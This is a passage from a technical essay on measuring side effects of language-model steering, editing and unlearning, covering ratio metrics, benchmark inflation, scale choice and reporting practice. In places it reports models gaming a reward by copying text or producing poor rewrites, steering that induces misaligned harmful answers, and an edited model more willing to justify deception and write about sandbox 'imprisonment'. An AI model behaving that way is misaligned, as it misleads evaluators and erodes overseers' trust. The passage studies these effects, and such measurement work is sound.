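For a model that already gives aligned answers a quarter of the time, $R$ rises about elevenfold as steering gets stronger. For a model that almost never gives them, the damage is the same, but $R$ ends up more than a third lower than it began because weak steering has little visible effect on such a rare behavior. A reader who doesn't know how often a model gave aligned answers before steering can't tell whether a run with weak steering makes a method look better or worse.

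Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, reached a similar result for cross-entropy, the measure of prediction error that language models are trained to minimize. As with KL divergence, a fully trained model starts at a minimum, so weak steering increases the error only with the square of the steering strength. In their simplified model, the coefficient of the squared term is half the variance in how strongly the steering vector favors some tokens over others.

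In tests on eleven language models with a million tokens of web text, the error curve was U-shaped around zero steering strength in every model and leveled off at high strengths. A transformer repeatedly rescales its internal state, so a very large steering vector makes everything else in that state negligible, and the output stops depending on the prompt. The intended effect levels off too, so $R$ becomes nearly constant again, but only because more steering hardly changes the model.

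### Where straight lines come from

By contrast with these quadratic results, Ong and colleagues found that straight lines fit most side effects of steering well, but they measured other behaviors, such as offering unrequested suggestions. Training hasn't pushed such behaviors to a maximum or minimum, so weak steering can increase or decrease them in proportion to its strength. Prediction error is different because training has already minimized it. Test scores such as MMLU accuracy probably fall in between, which would be consistent with weak steering sometimes improving them slightly.

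Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, assumes that safety and each ability correspond to fixed directions in the model's internal space, and derives from this that damage to abilities is proportional to the change in safety. An intervention shifts the model's internal state, and safety and each ability change by the length of that shift along their own directions. Doubling the shift doubles both changes, so $R$ is constant for any one direction of shift.

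The Pareto frontier can still be curved. If no shift may be longer than $L$, and the angle between the safety direction and the ability direction is $\theta$, then the largest safety gain available for a given change in ability is

$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C\cos\theta + \sin\theta\sqrt{L^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

With $L = 1$ and an angle of 60°, one shift gains 0.87 units of safety without changing the ability, and another gains 1 unit but changes the ability by 0.5. The two shifts point in different directions, so they are different interventions, each with its own straight trade-off line. Young warns that this holds only near the original model, because a large shift may rotate the directions.

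In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of intervention on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B: steering vectors, ordinary changes to one layer's weights, and LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights. They multiplied each finished intervention by a range of factors. In all three, the models' preference for the target concept rose linearly at first, then leveled off. Their ability to write a valid answer stayed near its maximum for small factors, then declined and leveled off.

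The formulas for these curves explained 94% to 99% of the variation on average for each method and model, but smooth curves are easy to fit with the eight or nine adjustable constants in each formula. The similarity between the three interventions is more informative because it suggests that results about steering may carry over to weight changes. But multiplying a finished update isn't the same as training for longer, so the study doesn't show how damage grows during training.

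Xu and colleagues also measured both quantities in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one outcome divided by the probability of the other. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 50% probability to 73%, but a 1% probability to only 2.7%. A straight line in log-odds is therefore usually a curve in percentage points, and a ratio that is constant in one unit may vary in the other.

An average curve can also be smoother than the curves for individual prompts. If each prompt has a sharp threshold at a different strength, the average rises gradually. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) describes steering that works on average but does nothing for some prompts and has the opposite effect on others. Braun attributes this to behaviors that no single direction represents well.

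### Thresholds and collapse

*PIVOT* (2026), which steers AI tutors toward particular teaching moves, found that the relevance and fluency of the answers stayed high at low and moderate steering strengths, then dropped sharply. $R$ would be close to zero below the strength at which the drop occurs and large above it, so no single value would describe the method. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* found a similar sudden drop during unlearning.

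The intended effect can also rise and then fall as strength increases. In *PIVOT*, the target moves were most common at moderate strengths. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) adjusts the model's output scores directly, and its success rate rose from 64.67% at a strength of 1.0 to 84.53% at 1.5, then fell at 2.0 and 2.5. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), accuracy rose and then fell smoothly as the strength increased. After such a peak, the trade-off curve bends back. A method might then produce the same intended effect of 30 points at two strengths, with 2 points of damage at the lower strength and 15 at the higher, so that $R$ is 0.07 in one run and 0.5 in the other.

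Even a measured side effect can shrink as the model gets worse. Cao, Lou and colleagues (*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, 2026) made steering vectors from a model that had learned to write insecure code. Adding them to an ordinary model made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. These answers became more common as steering strength increased, then less common at high strengths, where the text degenerated. The measure counts a harmful answer only if it is coherent, so a model that writes gibberish gets a perfect score. With this measure as $C$, $R$ could improve as the model's text became incoherent.

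Damage from training can also appear late. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) analyzes how fine-tuning on an ordinary task erodes a model's safety. If the first updates overlap with directions that matter for safety, damage begins at once and grows quadratically. If they don't, the model seems safe at first, but the path of training curves and can carry it into those directions later. This drift grows roughly with the square of training time, so if damage grows with the square of the drift, training for twice as long does about sixteen times the damage. A ratio of side effect to intended effect measured early in training would not predict this increase.

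### A side effect that hardly varies

Clear evidence of a fixed side effect, one that does not depend on the size of the intended effect, is harder to find, though one recent measure behaves as if it included one. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) steered four models on values such as security and hedonism by putting two, four or eight examples in the prompt. Their gain-normalized deviation, a form of $R$, divides the average shift in the other values by the size of the change in the target value. They argue that without this division, comparisons between interventions of different strengths can mislead.

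They also measured how closely the shifts in different values were correlated, but did not divide this figure by the intended effect. It stayed between 0.09 and 0.15 in all 48 combinations of model, value and number of examples, while the intended effect ranged from −0.18 to 0.83. The figure was almost the same for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite in its strongest run on hedonism (0.13) and GPT-4o-mini in its weakest (0.14), but dividing by the intended effect would give 0.16 for the first and 7 for the second.

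This is weak evidence that the side effect really stays the same size at every intervention strength. The measure uses rank correlations, which don't change if every shift doubles in size, so there is little reason to expect it to grow with strength. Dividing such a measure by the intended effect would make it depend on strength when it didn't before.

### Training on a normalized measure

If $R$ varies with strength, selecting or training a model for a low $R$ may amount to selecting a particular strength. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when a normalized side effect is the training target.

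They asked language models to rewrite texts with specified changes to reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Formulas scored each attribute from 0 to 1, which made every text a point in a four-dimensional space. A request is then an arrow from the original text to a target, and the rewrite is an arrow from the original to wherever the new text lands. If $E$ is the movement in the requested direction and $C$ is the movement at right angles to it, their measure of side effects is

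$$\text{side-effect share} = \frac{C}{\sqrt{E^2 + C^2}}$$

When $E$ is positive, this equals $R/\sqrt{1+R^2}$, so it gives the same ranking of rewrites as $R$. A second measure, miscalibration, is the size of the overshoot or shortfall in the requested direction, divided by the size of the request. Returning a text unchanged gives a miscalibration of 1.

The main test had 2,048 requests, each for changes to three of the four attributes. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median side-effect share, 0.718, which corresponds to an $R$ of about 1.03, so its typical rewrite contained about as much unwanted change as wanted change. Larger models were better calibrated, but their side-effect shares were only slightly lower. More detailed prompts didn't solve the problem either. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one closest to the target helped, but took a lot of computation.

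Chang and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a higher reward. This experiment used only reading difficulty and formality, and each request changed one of them. They tried rewarding low miscalibration, a low side-effect share, or low total error, which is the distance between the rewrite and the target. These are the averages on 1,024 new requests:

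| | Total error | Miscalibration | Side-effect share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Untrained, best of 128 rewrites | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained for low miscalibration | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained for a low side-effect share | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained for low total error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training for a low side-effect share nearly eliminated side effects but produced the worst rewrites in the table. Its miscalibration of 1.463 is worse than a model would get by returning every text unchanged. Some rewrites must have moved in the opposite direction or made more than twice the requested change, because the average could not otherwise exceed 1. Neither mistake raises the share, which depends only on how much of the movement is sideways. Chang and colleagues suspect that the reward left too much unspecified, since very different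 rewrites could receive the same reward.

A simpler explanation for the untrained model's good share is that it copied the original text in 135 of the 1,024 cases (13.2%). A copy has no side effects and no intended effect, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. The study treats copying as a trivial way to do well on this measure. The model stopped copying after it was trained for low total error.

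This explains an odd result in the table. The untrained model has a slightly better share than the model trained for low total error (0.147 against 0.160), even though its error is two and a half times as large. If each copy was counted as 0, the untrained model's average on the texts it changed was about 0.169, and its advantage disappears.

Copying may also affect another of Chang and colleagues' findings. Texts that are harder to read are usually more formal, and the models struggled with requests that went against this pattern. When requests changed both attributes, the untrained model had a share of 0.330 on those that went against the pattern and 0.216 on those that followed it. After training for low total error, the shares were 0.317 and 0.322. They interpret the smaller gap as better independent control of the two attributes. But almost all of the change came from a higher share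 on requests that followed the pattern, perhaps partly because the trained model had stopped leaving texts unchanged.

Choosing between copies of a model saved during training carries a similar risk. If damage grows with the square of the intended effect, the first copy will have the lowest $R$ because it has barely changed. If training does a fixed amount of damage regardless of the intended effect, the copy with the largest intended effect will have the lowest $R$, however much damage it has done. Requiring a minimum intended effect prevents the first outcome, and limiting damage prevents the second.

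SPLIT, the training method of Xu and colleagues, combines two penalties by addition, without division. The first is for losing the ability to write valid answers, and the second is for expressing the target concept too weakly. The second penalty falls to zero once the preference for the concept reaches a set margin, so doing nothing is penalized and pushing far past the margin brings no further benefit. For steering vectors on Gemma-2-9B, SPLIT scored 1.85 out of 2 for expressing the concept, against 1.70 for the best alternatives, and it also had the best harmonic mean of concept, relevance and fluency. For the two kinds of weight change on the same model, SPLIT had the highest concept scores, but another method, RePS, had a slightly better harmonic mean.

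## Whether the two quantities can be measured well enough to divide

Even if a method's side effect grows in exact proportion to its intended effect, researchers can only divide their measurements of the two. Suppose a test overstates the intended effect by a factor of $f$ and detects only a share $d$ of the side effect. Then

$$R_{\text{measured}} = \frac{dC}{fE} = \frac{d}{f}\,R$$

Overstating the success rate and testing for too few kinds of damage both make the ratio look too good, and the two errors multiply. If $f$ and $d$ were the same for every method, the ranking of methods would still be correct. In model editing, where researchers have checked both kinds of test, $f$ and $d$ differ greatly between methods.

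### One edit and three tests

Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *CoME*, give the example of a model that names Microsoft as the maker of Motion, an Apple product. After researchers edit this fact, they test three properties:

| Property | Example prompt | Correct answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy: the edit works on the original wording | "Motion, a product manufactured by" | Apple |
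| Generalization: the edit works on other wordings | "Motion, created by" | Apple |
| Specificity, or locality: other facts stay the same | "Windows was developed by" | Microsoft |

The rise in efficacy is the usual measure of $E$, and the fall in locality is the usual measure of $C$. Many benchmarks combine all three properties in a harmonic mean.

The definition of success can be lenient. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts for testing edits. Its efficacy score is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one. An edit that leaves the new answer at 2% and the old one at 1% counts as a success, although the model would almost never give the new answer. An edit that leaves them at 95% and 1% counts the same. The paper also reports the average gap between the two probabilities, and that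 gap is 1 point for the first edit and 94 points for the second.

The scores also need to be compared with the unedited model's. On CounterFact, Jung and colleagues found that unedited GPT-J scored 15.2% on efficacy and 83.5% on locality. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, it scored 98.9% and 73.7%. The intended effect $E$ is therefore 83.7 points, the side effect $C$ is 9.8 points, and their ratio $R$ is 0.12. Without the baselines, the ratio would be locality's 26.3-point shortfall from 100% divided by 98.9, or 0.27.

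### Inflated success rates

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six editing methods under more realistic conditions. They asked models 19,249 ordinary questions, then edited the models, one fact at a time, to correct their wrong answers. Llama-2-7B then correctly answered an average of 38.5% of the questions it had missed, whereas earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%. Harder questions explain little of the gap. When the researchers changed only the testing procedure on CounterFact itself, average success across models and methods fell from 96.5% to 55.7%.

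The standard procedure uses teacher forcing, which means that the test supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer at every step, whatever the model would have written. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model receives "Horacio" before it has to produce "Coppola". The test also cuts the answer off at the correct length and gives partial credit for matching tokens. Yang and colleagues varied these conditions separately on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8B. Their results can be arranged so that each row adds one realistic condition to those above it:

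| Testing condition | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard procedure | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| The prompt includes task instructions | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| The model continues from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| A language model grades the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

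FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, while WISE and GRACE store edits in a separate memory. If ROME and WISE each did 2 points of damage, their ratios would be almost equal under the standard procedure (0.020 and 0.022), but they would be 0.036 and 0.19 under the most realistic conditions.

Some of these failures could count as side effects instead. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating the name. A researcher could count the edit as a failure, which lowers $E$, or say that it worked but damaged the model's ability to stop, which raises $C$. Both choices make $R$ worse, but by different amounts.

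Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits in a row to the same model and measured both efficacy and locality under each procedure. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, with the shortfall in locality as $C$:

| | Standard: efficacy | Locality | $R$ | Realistic: efficacy | Locality | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 97.3% | 42.0% | 0.60 | 53.1% | 7.2% | 1.7 |
| WISE | 80.2% | 67.6% | 0.40 | 19.5% | 18.4% | 4.2 |
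| GRACE | 37.0% | 100% | 0 | 1.5% | 100% | 0 |

WISE has a better ratio than FT-M under the standard procedure and a much worse one under realistic conditions. The same reversal occurs in Llama-3-8B, but in Mistral-7B, FT-M has the better ratio in both settings. GRACE has a perfect ratio in all three models, even though its edits almost never work under realistic conditions.

A study can also measure one effect with the intervention active and the other with it inactive. In *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hossain and Kagal (2025) used editing methods to make Llama-2-7B forget fictional authors. One method, WISE, kept nearly all of the model's performance on other topics, but the implementation they used did not apply its edits while the model was writing answers. A low $C$ from written answers is therefore weak evidence about WISE if $E$ comes from a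 test in which the edits are active.

Steering studies can overstate success too. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), very strong steering almost always shifted the gap between the model's scores for two answers, but the model's text was often incoherent or off-topic. If $E$ were measured by the score gap, it would be large even when the text was useless.

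### Damage that narrow tests miss

CounterFact checks locality with facts about similar subjects. If an edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the test asks about another native French speaker, such as Montesquieu. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, noticed that some damage appears only when the prompt mentions the edited subject. After they used ROME to change the Louvre's location to Rome in a small GPT-2 model, the model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" when the prompt mentioned the Louvre.

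Their benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement in front of each locality question. The extra sentence confuses even an unedited model, so the damage is the additional loss after editing. These are the results for GPT-J, where FT-L is fine-tuning with a limit on how far the weights can move:

| | CounterFact locality | Points lost | CounterFact+ locality | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
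| Unedited | 83% | | 63% | |
| FT-L | 79% | 4 | 54% | 9 |
| ROME | 79% | 4 | 33% | 30 |
| MEMIT | 82% | 1 | 40% | 23 |

MEMIT does the least damage on the first test and FT-L on the second. Neither test gives the single correct value of $C$, because the harm to users depends on how often they mention an edited subject before asking about something else. If 1% of prompts did this, ROME's average loss would be about 4.3 points, close to the CounterFact figure. In a long conversation about the Louvre, the loss would be much closer to 30 points.

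Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the edited and unedited models on the same prompts. The locality score compares the probabilities of only two answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", so it does not detect a rise in the probability of "Vatican". KL divergence covers every possible next token. In GPT-J, the divergence was about eleven times as high on CounterFact+ as on CounterFact for MEMIT, five times for ROME and 1.6 times for FT-L. In GPT-2 XL, the two measures ranked FT-L and MEMIT differently on CounterFact+. FT-L kept more correct answers (38% against 32%), but MEMIT had a slightly lower KL divergence.

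KL divergence is less informative when a method has been trained to reduce it. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains an editor with a penalty on the KL divergence for unrelated inputs. The penalty compares each edited model with the one just before it, so thousands of small changes could still add up to a large departure from the original model.

Both kinds of error affect ROME. In Llama-3-8B, the standard procedure overstated its success by a factor of about 1.8, and in GPT-J, CounterFact detected about 13% of the loss that CounterFact+ detected. If both errors occurred in one study, the measured $R$ would be about a thirteenth of its value under the stricter tests. This is a rough estimate because the figures come from different models.

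Steering research shows the same gap between narrow and broad tests. Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on a supplied text when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The models kept their general ability and their accuracy on questions without a text, but they became more likely to follow irrelevant or misleading texts.

### Searching for unexpected side effects

All of these tests require researchers to guess in advance what might go wrong. Pope and colleagues, who found the drift toward Belarusian and Albanian politics after ten edits, start from the models' answers instead.

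The researchers first group prompts by subject and collect free-form answers from the original and modified models. For each group, a language model reads about 20 answers from each and proposes a hypothesis about how they differ. A second language model receives the hypothesis and one new answer at a time, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model. It isn't told which model wrote the answer. If the hypothesis is useful, the two models' answers will get different ratings. The researchers keep hypotheses that pass a significance test, corrected to limit the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

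To check the procedure, they gave one copy of a model a hidden persona, such as a strong interest in art, and repeated this for 36 personas. At least one hypothesis identified the persona in every run. They then studied three real interventions: the ten ROME edits to Llama3-8B, an attempt to make Llama-2-7B forget Harry Potter, and reasoning distillation, which trained Llama-3.1-8B on another model's step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the number of validated hypotheses, averaged over three runs:

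| Prompts | Hypotheses tested | Reasoning distillation | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: statements about traits and goals | 135 | 108 | 41 | 0 |
| BOLD: openings of Wikipedia sentences | 50 | 25.3 | 37.3 | 10 |
| TruthfulQA: questions that invite misconceptions | 15 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 0.7 |

Ten edits to single facts produced 41 detectable differences on prompts about personality and goals. Unlearning barely changed those answers, but when the model completed sentences about people and other entities, it more often left blanks or made factual errors. These differences were mild. A study that used only the Persona prompts would have measured the side effect of unlearning as zero.

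Distillation made the model reason step by step, as intended, and also made it more supportive of human oversight and less willing to endorse harm. The procedure finds all kinds of differences, so someone has to decide which ones were intended and which are harmful.

On the single-token yes-or-no test mentioned earlier, editing changed the probability of agreement by an average of only 1.5 percentage points across the 135 Persona categories. The size of the change was almost uncorrelated with how well the hypotheses distinguished the models' written answers. For example, the probability changed by about 1 point on statements about escaping a sandbox, yet the edited model was more inclined to write about its "imprisonment".

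The standard editing metrics gave yet another impression, with efficacy rising from 35.8% to 98.3% and locality at 80.3%, so $R$ was about 0.32. The locality score reflects some damage, but it doesn't show that the model had become more willing to justify deception.

The number of validated hypotheses would be a poor choice for $C$ because it can't exceed the number of prompt groups, and one hypothesis often bundles several differences. It also depends on the amount of testing and on the model that does the rating. Pope and colleagues used 200 ratings per hypothesis for editing but 120 for distillation, and more ratings can detect smaller differences. For editing, they validated an average of 29 hypotheses per set of prompts with their usual rating model, 17 with GPT-5-nano and 14 with a small Gemini model.

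### When a side effect counts as success

A test can also count a change toward the wrong quantity. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025) steered models away from social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. Aggregate scores hid this difference. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning entangles unrelated behaviors in the model's internal activity, which makes steering less precise.

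An invented example shows how this can distort $R$. Suppose steering changes a model's answers from 40% stereotypical, 30% anti-stereotypical and 30% unrelated to 38%, 45% and 17%. A study that defines success as the rise in anti-stereotypical answers would report an intended effect of 15 points, but stereotypical answers fell by only 2 points, and the other 13 came from unrelated answers. If the study also found 1 point of damage elsewhere, $R$ would be 1/15, or about 0.07. If it instead counted only the 2-point fall as the intended effect and the 13 points as a side effect, $R$ would be 14/2, or 7.

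This error is worse than an ordinary inflated success rate because the same 13 points are missing from the numerator and added to the denominator. Reporting how each type of answer changed, instead of a single bias score, would reveal the error.

### The choice of scale

Even with perfect measurements, researchers have to choose units. They usually report accuracy in percentage points, but sometimes use log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which give a one-point change more weight near 0% or 100% than near 50%.

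Suppose methods P and Q both start from a model that complies with 20% of harmful requests and answers 90% of ordinary questions correctly.

| | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 20% → 10% | 20% → 1% |
| Accuracy on ordinary questions | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% |
| $R$ in percentage points | 2/10 = 0.20 | 5/19 = 0.26 |
| $R$ in log-odds | 0.20/0.81 = 0.25 | 0.46/3.21 = 0.14 |

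In the same experiment, P is better in percentage points and Q is better in log-odds. The right scale depends on the harm. If every harmful answer does about the same damage, percentage points are appropriate because they are proportional to the number of such answers. If an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works, a reduction of one point matters more when the success rate is already near zero. With independent attempts, the attacker needs 10 on average at a 10% success rate and 100 at 1%, so log-odds are closer to what the developer cares about.

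Dividing each effect by the room available for it preserves the ranking when the methods start from the same model, because it rescales every ratio by the same factor. Here it would divide both intended effects by 20 and both side effects by 90, which changes the ratios to 0.044 and 0.058 but leaves P ahead. The ranking can change when methods start from different models, because the divisors then differ.

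Floors and ceilings limit how much change a score can show on any scale. FT-M had 100% efficacy under the standard editing procedure, so a stronger edit could do more damage but could not score any higher. A low starting score limits the damage that a test can show. On ZsRE, another editing benchmark, Jung and colleagues found that unedited GPT-J had a locality of 27.0%, so no method could lose more than 27 points. MEMIT lost 0.4 points, within the margin of error, and its $R$ was about 0.006, a twentieth of its $R$ on CounterFact with the same model and number of edits. The low starting score is probably not the only reason for this gap, because the two benchmarks also ask different kinds of questions. Llama-3's locality on ZsRE rose from 37.6% to 47.0% after 10,000 edits with another method, PMET, perhaps because the model learned the format of the questions from the edits.

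Some scores are unsuitable for division. Forget quality, which appears as a logarithm in the GRU results, is a p-value. Hossain and Kagal found values of 0.12 for one version of ROME and about $4\times10^{-21}$ for one version of WISE. With denominators that far apart, the side effect would hardly influence the ranking. Taking logarithms shrinks the range, but a p-value still depends on the number of test questions as well as how much the model forgot.

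### Which alternatives share these problems

Every alternative to $R$ is also distorted when the measurements miss some of the damage. An undivided side effect will be underestimated, a comparison at equal damage will match the wrong runs, and a trade-off curve will look too flat. A combined score has the same weakness. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a harmonic-mean benchmark like the one used in *AxBench* does not explicitly test whether steering changes other concepts.

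An inflated intended effect distorts everything except the side effect, which is one advantage of reporting $C$ separately. Misclassified changes, like those in the stereotype example, distort the side effect too.

The alternatives differ more in how a change of scale affects them. Converting a measure to log-odds never changes which of two results is higher, so it can't change whether one operating point dominates another or which method wins a matched comparison. Neither P nor Q dominates the other on either scale. Rankings by weighted difference, however, can change. With an exchange rate of 0.3, P beats Q by 1.0 to 0.7 in percentage points, but Q beats P by 0.50 to 0.04 in log-odds. A developer who changes scale would have to choose a new exchange rate, and no constant rate in log-odds is equivalent to a constant rate in points. Rankings by product, harmonic mean or area under a curve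 can also change with the scale.

When $C$ is an average of several tests, as in SteerScope, whether one method dominates another can depend on the scale. Converting each test to log-odds before averaging gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, so the method with the lower average in percentage points can have the higher average in log-odds.

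## What a study should report

In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared three unlearning methods by trying to make language models forget ten of the 200 fictional authors in TOFU. GD (gradient difference) combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. KL uses the same gradient ascent but protects the retain set by penalizing KL divergence from the original model. The third method was NPO, with no term to protect the retain set.

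For Llama-3.1-8B, the published figures give an $R$ of −0.15 for the KL method, 0.24 for GD and 0.69 for NPO. A reader who saw only these ratios would choose the KL method, even though it reduced the forget-set score by only 2.0 points, from 49.8, and the model had forgotten almost nothing. GD reduced the score by 6.3 points and NPO by 22.9, so the methods that removed more have worse ratios. The KL method's ratio is negative because its retain-set score rose by 0.3 points, and the formula divides that small gain by the 2.0-point reduction.

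On Qwen3-8B, the KL method had the worst ratio of the three methods. It reduced the forget-set score by 26.8 points and the retain-set score by 24.3, so $R$ was 0.91, compared with 0.50 for GD and 0.86 for NPO.

Lin and colleagues don't publish these ratios. They keep the forget-set and retain-set results separate because a single score would hide the trade-off.

### Both changes and the starting scores

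A study should report the intended effect and the side effect in their original units, along with the unmodified model's score on each test. The starting score shows how far performance could have fallen. Reporting the lowest plausible score also helps, because it isn't always zero.

Lin and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 100 by the share of words they had in common with a reference answer. One unlearned model's answer left out the professions of an author's parents, the main point of the reference answer, and still scored 22.5. Another answer described the wrong author and scored 16.9. If a model that had never seen the ten authors scored 20, NPO's drop from 49.8 to 27.0 would be about three quarters of the possible drop, although it is less than half of the starting score.

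Studies should also count blank answers and refusals. After GD, Qwen3-8B with a search tool scored only 4.1 on the forget set, but this is poor evidence of forgetting because the model left 58% of the forget-set answers and 53% of the retain-set answers blank.

### The strengths tried

Lin and colleagues ran each method at one setting. All three used the same learning rate, but GD and the KL method trained for five passes through the forget set and NPO for ten, so NPO's larger changes may come partly from the extra training. If GD's ratio stayed at 0.24, it would lose about 5.5 points on the retain set when removing 22.9 points, far less than NPO's 15.8, but we can't tell from a single setting whether the ratio would stay the same.

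Researchers should list every intervention strength they tried and the rule they used to pick one. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluation bodies, tells evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, and why they kept the final one. It also tells them to choose settings on different questions from those they report results on, and suggests 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final test as a starting point. The guidance is for capability tests, but choosing a steering coefficient that scored well by chance biases a result in the same way as choosing a prompt that did.

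Two other checklists include similar items. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) calls for reporting a classifier's threshold and the rule and data used to choose it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for reporting how uncertainty about the setup could affect rankings.

### Error bars

Researchers usually test a model on the same questions before and after an intervention. They should calculate the confidence interval from the difference in score on each question, because this cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows the benefit on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. For two typical models that solve about half the questions, an unpaired comparison can detect a difference of about 11 points. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging several answers to each question reduces it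 to between 2 and 4. The gain may be larger for an intervention, since a model and its modified version are often more alike than two separate models.

A study should also say what its intervals cover. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the wider population is wider, and two models can differ significantly on the benchmark questions but not on the population. A claim that unlearning damaged a model's general ability is about the wider population, so it needs the wider interval.

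Standard formulas can give confidence intervals that are too narrow when a test has few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. For a single accuracy score, they recommend the Wilson interval, which is available in standard software, or a simple Bayesian one.

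Related questions cause a further problem. Lin and colleagues published paired bootstrap intervals based on 200 forget-set questions, but these cover only ten authors, with 20 questions each. If a method erases one author more thoroughly than another, the 20 results for each author will tend to move together. With a correlation of $\rho$ between questions about the same author, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

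$$1 + (20-1)\rho$$

At a correlation of just 0.05, this factor is 1.95, which makes the interval about 1.4 times as wide. The KL method's interval for forgetting would then include zero, and Fieller's method would give no bounded interval for the KL method's $R$.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) resamples related items as whole groups. Lin and colleagues could resample authors the same way, but ten is a small number to resample, so testing more authors would help more.

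### A control of equal strength

A control shows how much of each change comes from the intervention's content and how much would come from any disturbance of the same size. For example, *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, an audit from September 2026, steered Qwen2.5-1.5B to follow a supplied text when it contradicted the model's memorized answer. The audit compared its steering direction with random directions of the same length, using 137 questions that the model could answer from memory.

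| Coefficient | Answers that follow the text | KL divergence | KL divergence, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 56.9% | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| 30 | 58.4% | 0.170 | 0.095 |
| 40 | 56.2% | 0.303 | 0.181 |

The share of answers that followed the text stayed at about 45% with random directions, so the intended effect depends on the direction, while much of the KL divergence does not.

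The researchers also counted how many individual answers got better or worse. At a coefficient of 20, steering improved 10.2% of answers and worsened none. At 25, it improved 11.7% and worsened 1.5%. The net gain is 10.2 points in both cases, so an average would hide the harm at 25. The 1.5% is only two questions, though, and seeing no harm in 137 questions is compatible with a true rate of harm of about 2%.

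They chose 20 because it was the largest coefficient they tested that passed all of their side-effect checks, including the KL limit of 0.1. The MMLU check was weak. Accuracy fell from 42.3% to 40.0% on 1,000 questions, and they accepted the drop because it was about one standard error, but a true loss of 6 points would also fit that result. To show that a side effect is small, researchers need to set a tolerable loss in advance and show that the confidence interval excludes anything larger. The audit tested the intended effect of two kinds of reinforcement learning this way and showed that it was within 4.4 points of zero, although that margin came from another result in the same study.

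For unlearning, the retain set provides a partial control. After NPO, Llama-3.1-8B lost 15.8 points on authors it was supposed to remember, so only about 7 of the 22.9 points lost on the forget set were specific to the target authors. For GD, about 5 of the 6.3 points lost were specific to them. A random weight change of the same size as the unlearning update would be a closer equivalent to a random steering direction.

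### Exclusion rules

Researchers often exclude incoherent answers, or behaviors that an intervention barely changed. They should set these exclusion rules before seeing the results, because an intervention can change what gets excluded.

This happened in the context-grounding audit. The researchers first counted only answers that clearly followed either the text or the model's memory, and measured the share that followed the text. When they steered one trained model away from the text, 41% of its answers clearly followed neither, compared with 27% when they steered it in a random direction. For a larger trained model, steering appeared to lower the share of answers that followed the text by 4.0 points when such unclear answers were left out. The fall was 16.2 points when the researchers counted every question in a set chosen before steering.

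Minimum-effect thresholds for $R$ carry the same risk, because someone who sets the threshold after seeing the results could choose the winner. In Lin and colleagues' results on Llama-3.1-8B, a minimum of 5 points of forgetting would exclude the KL method and leave GD with the best ratio. A minimum of 7 points would also exclude GD, and NPO would win by default.

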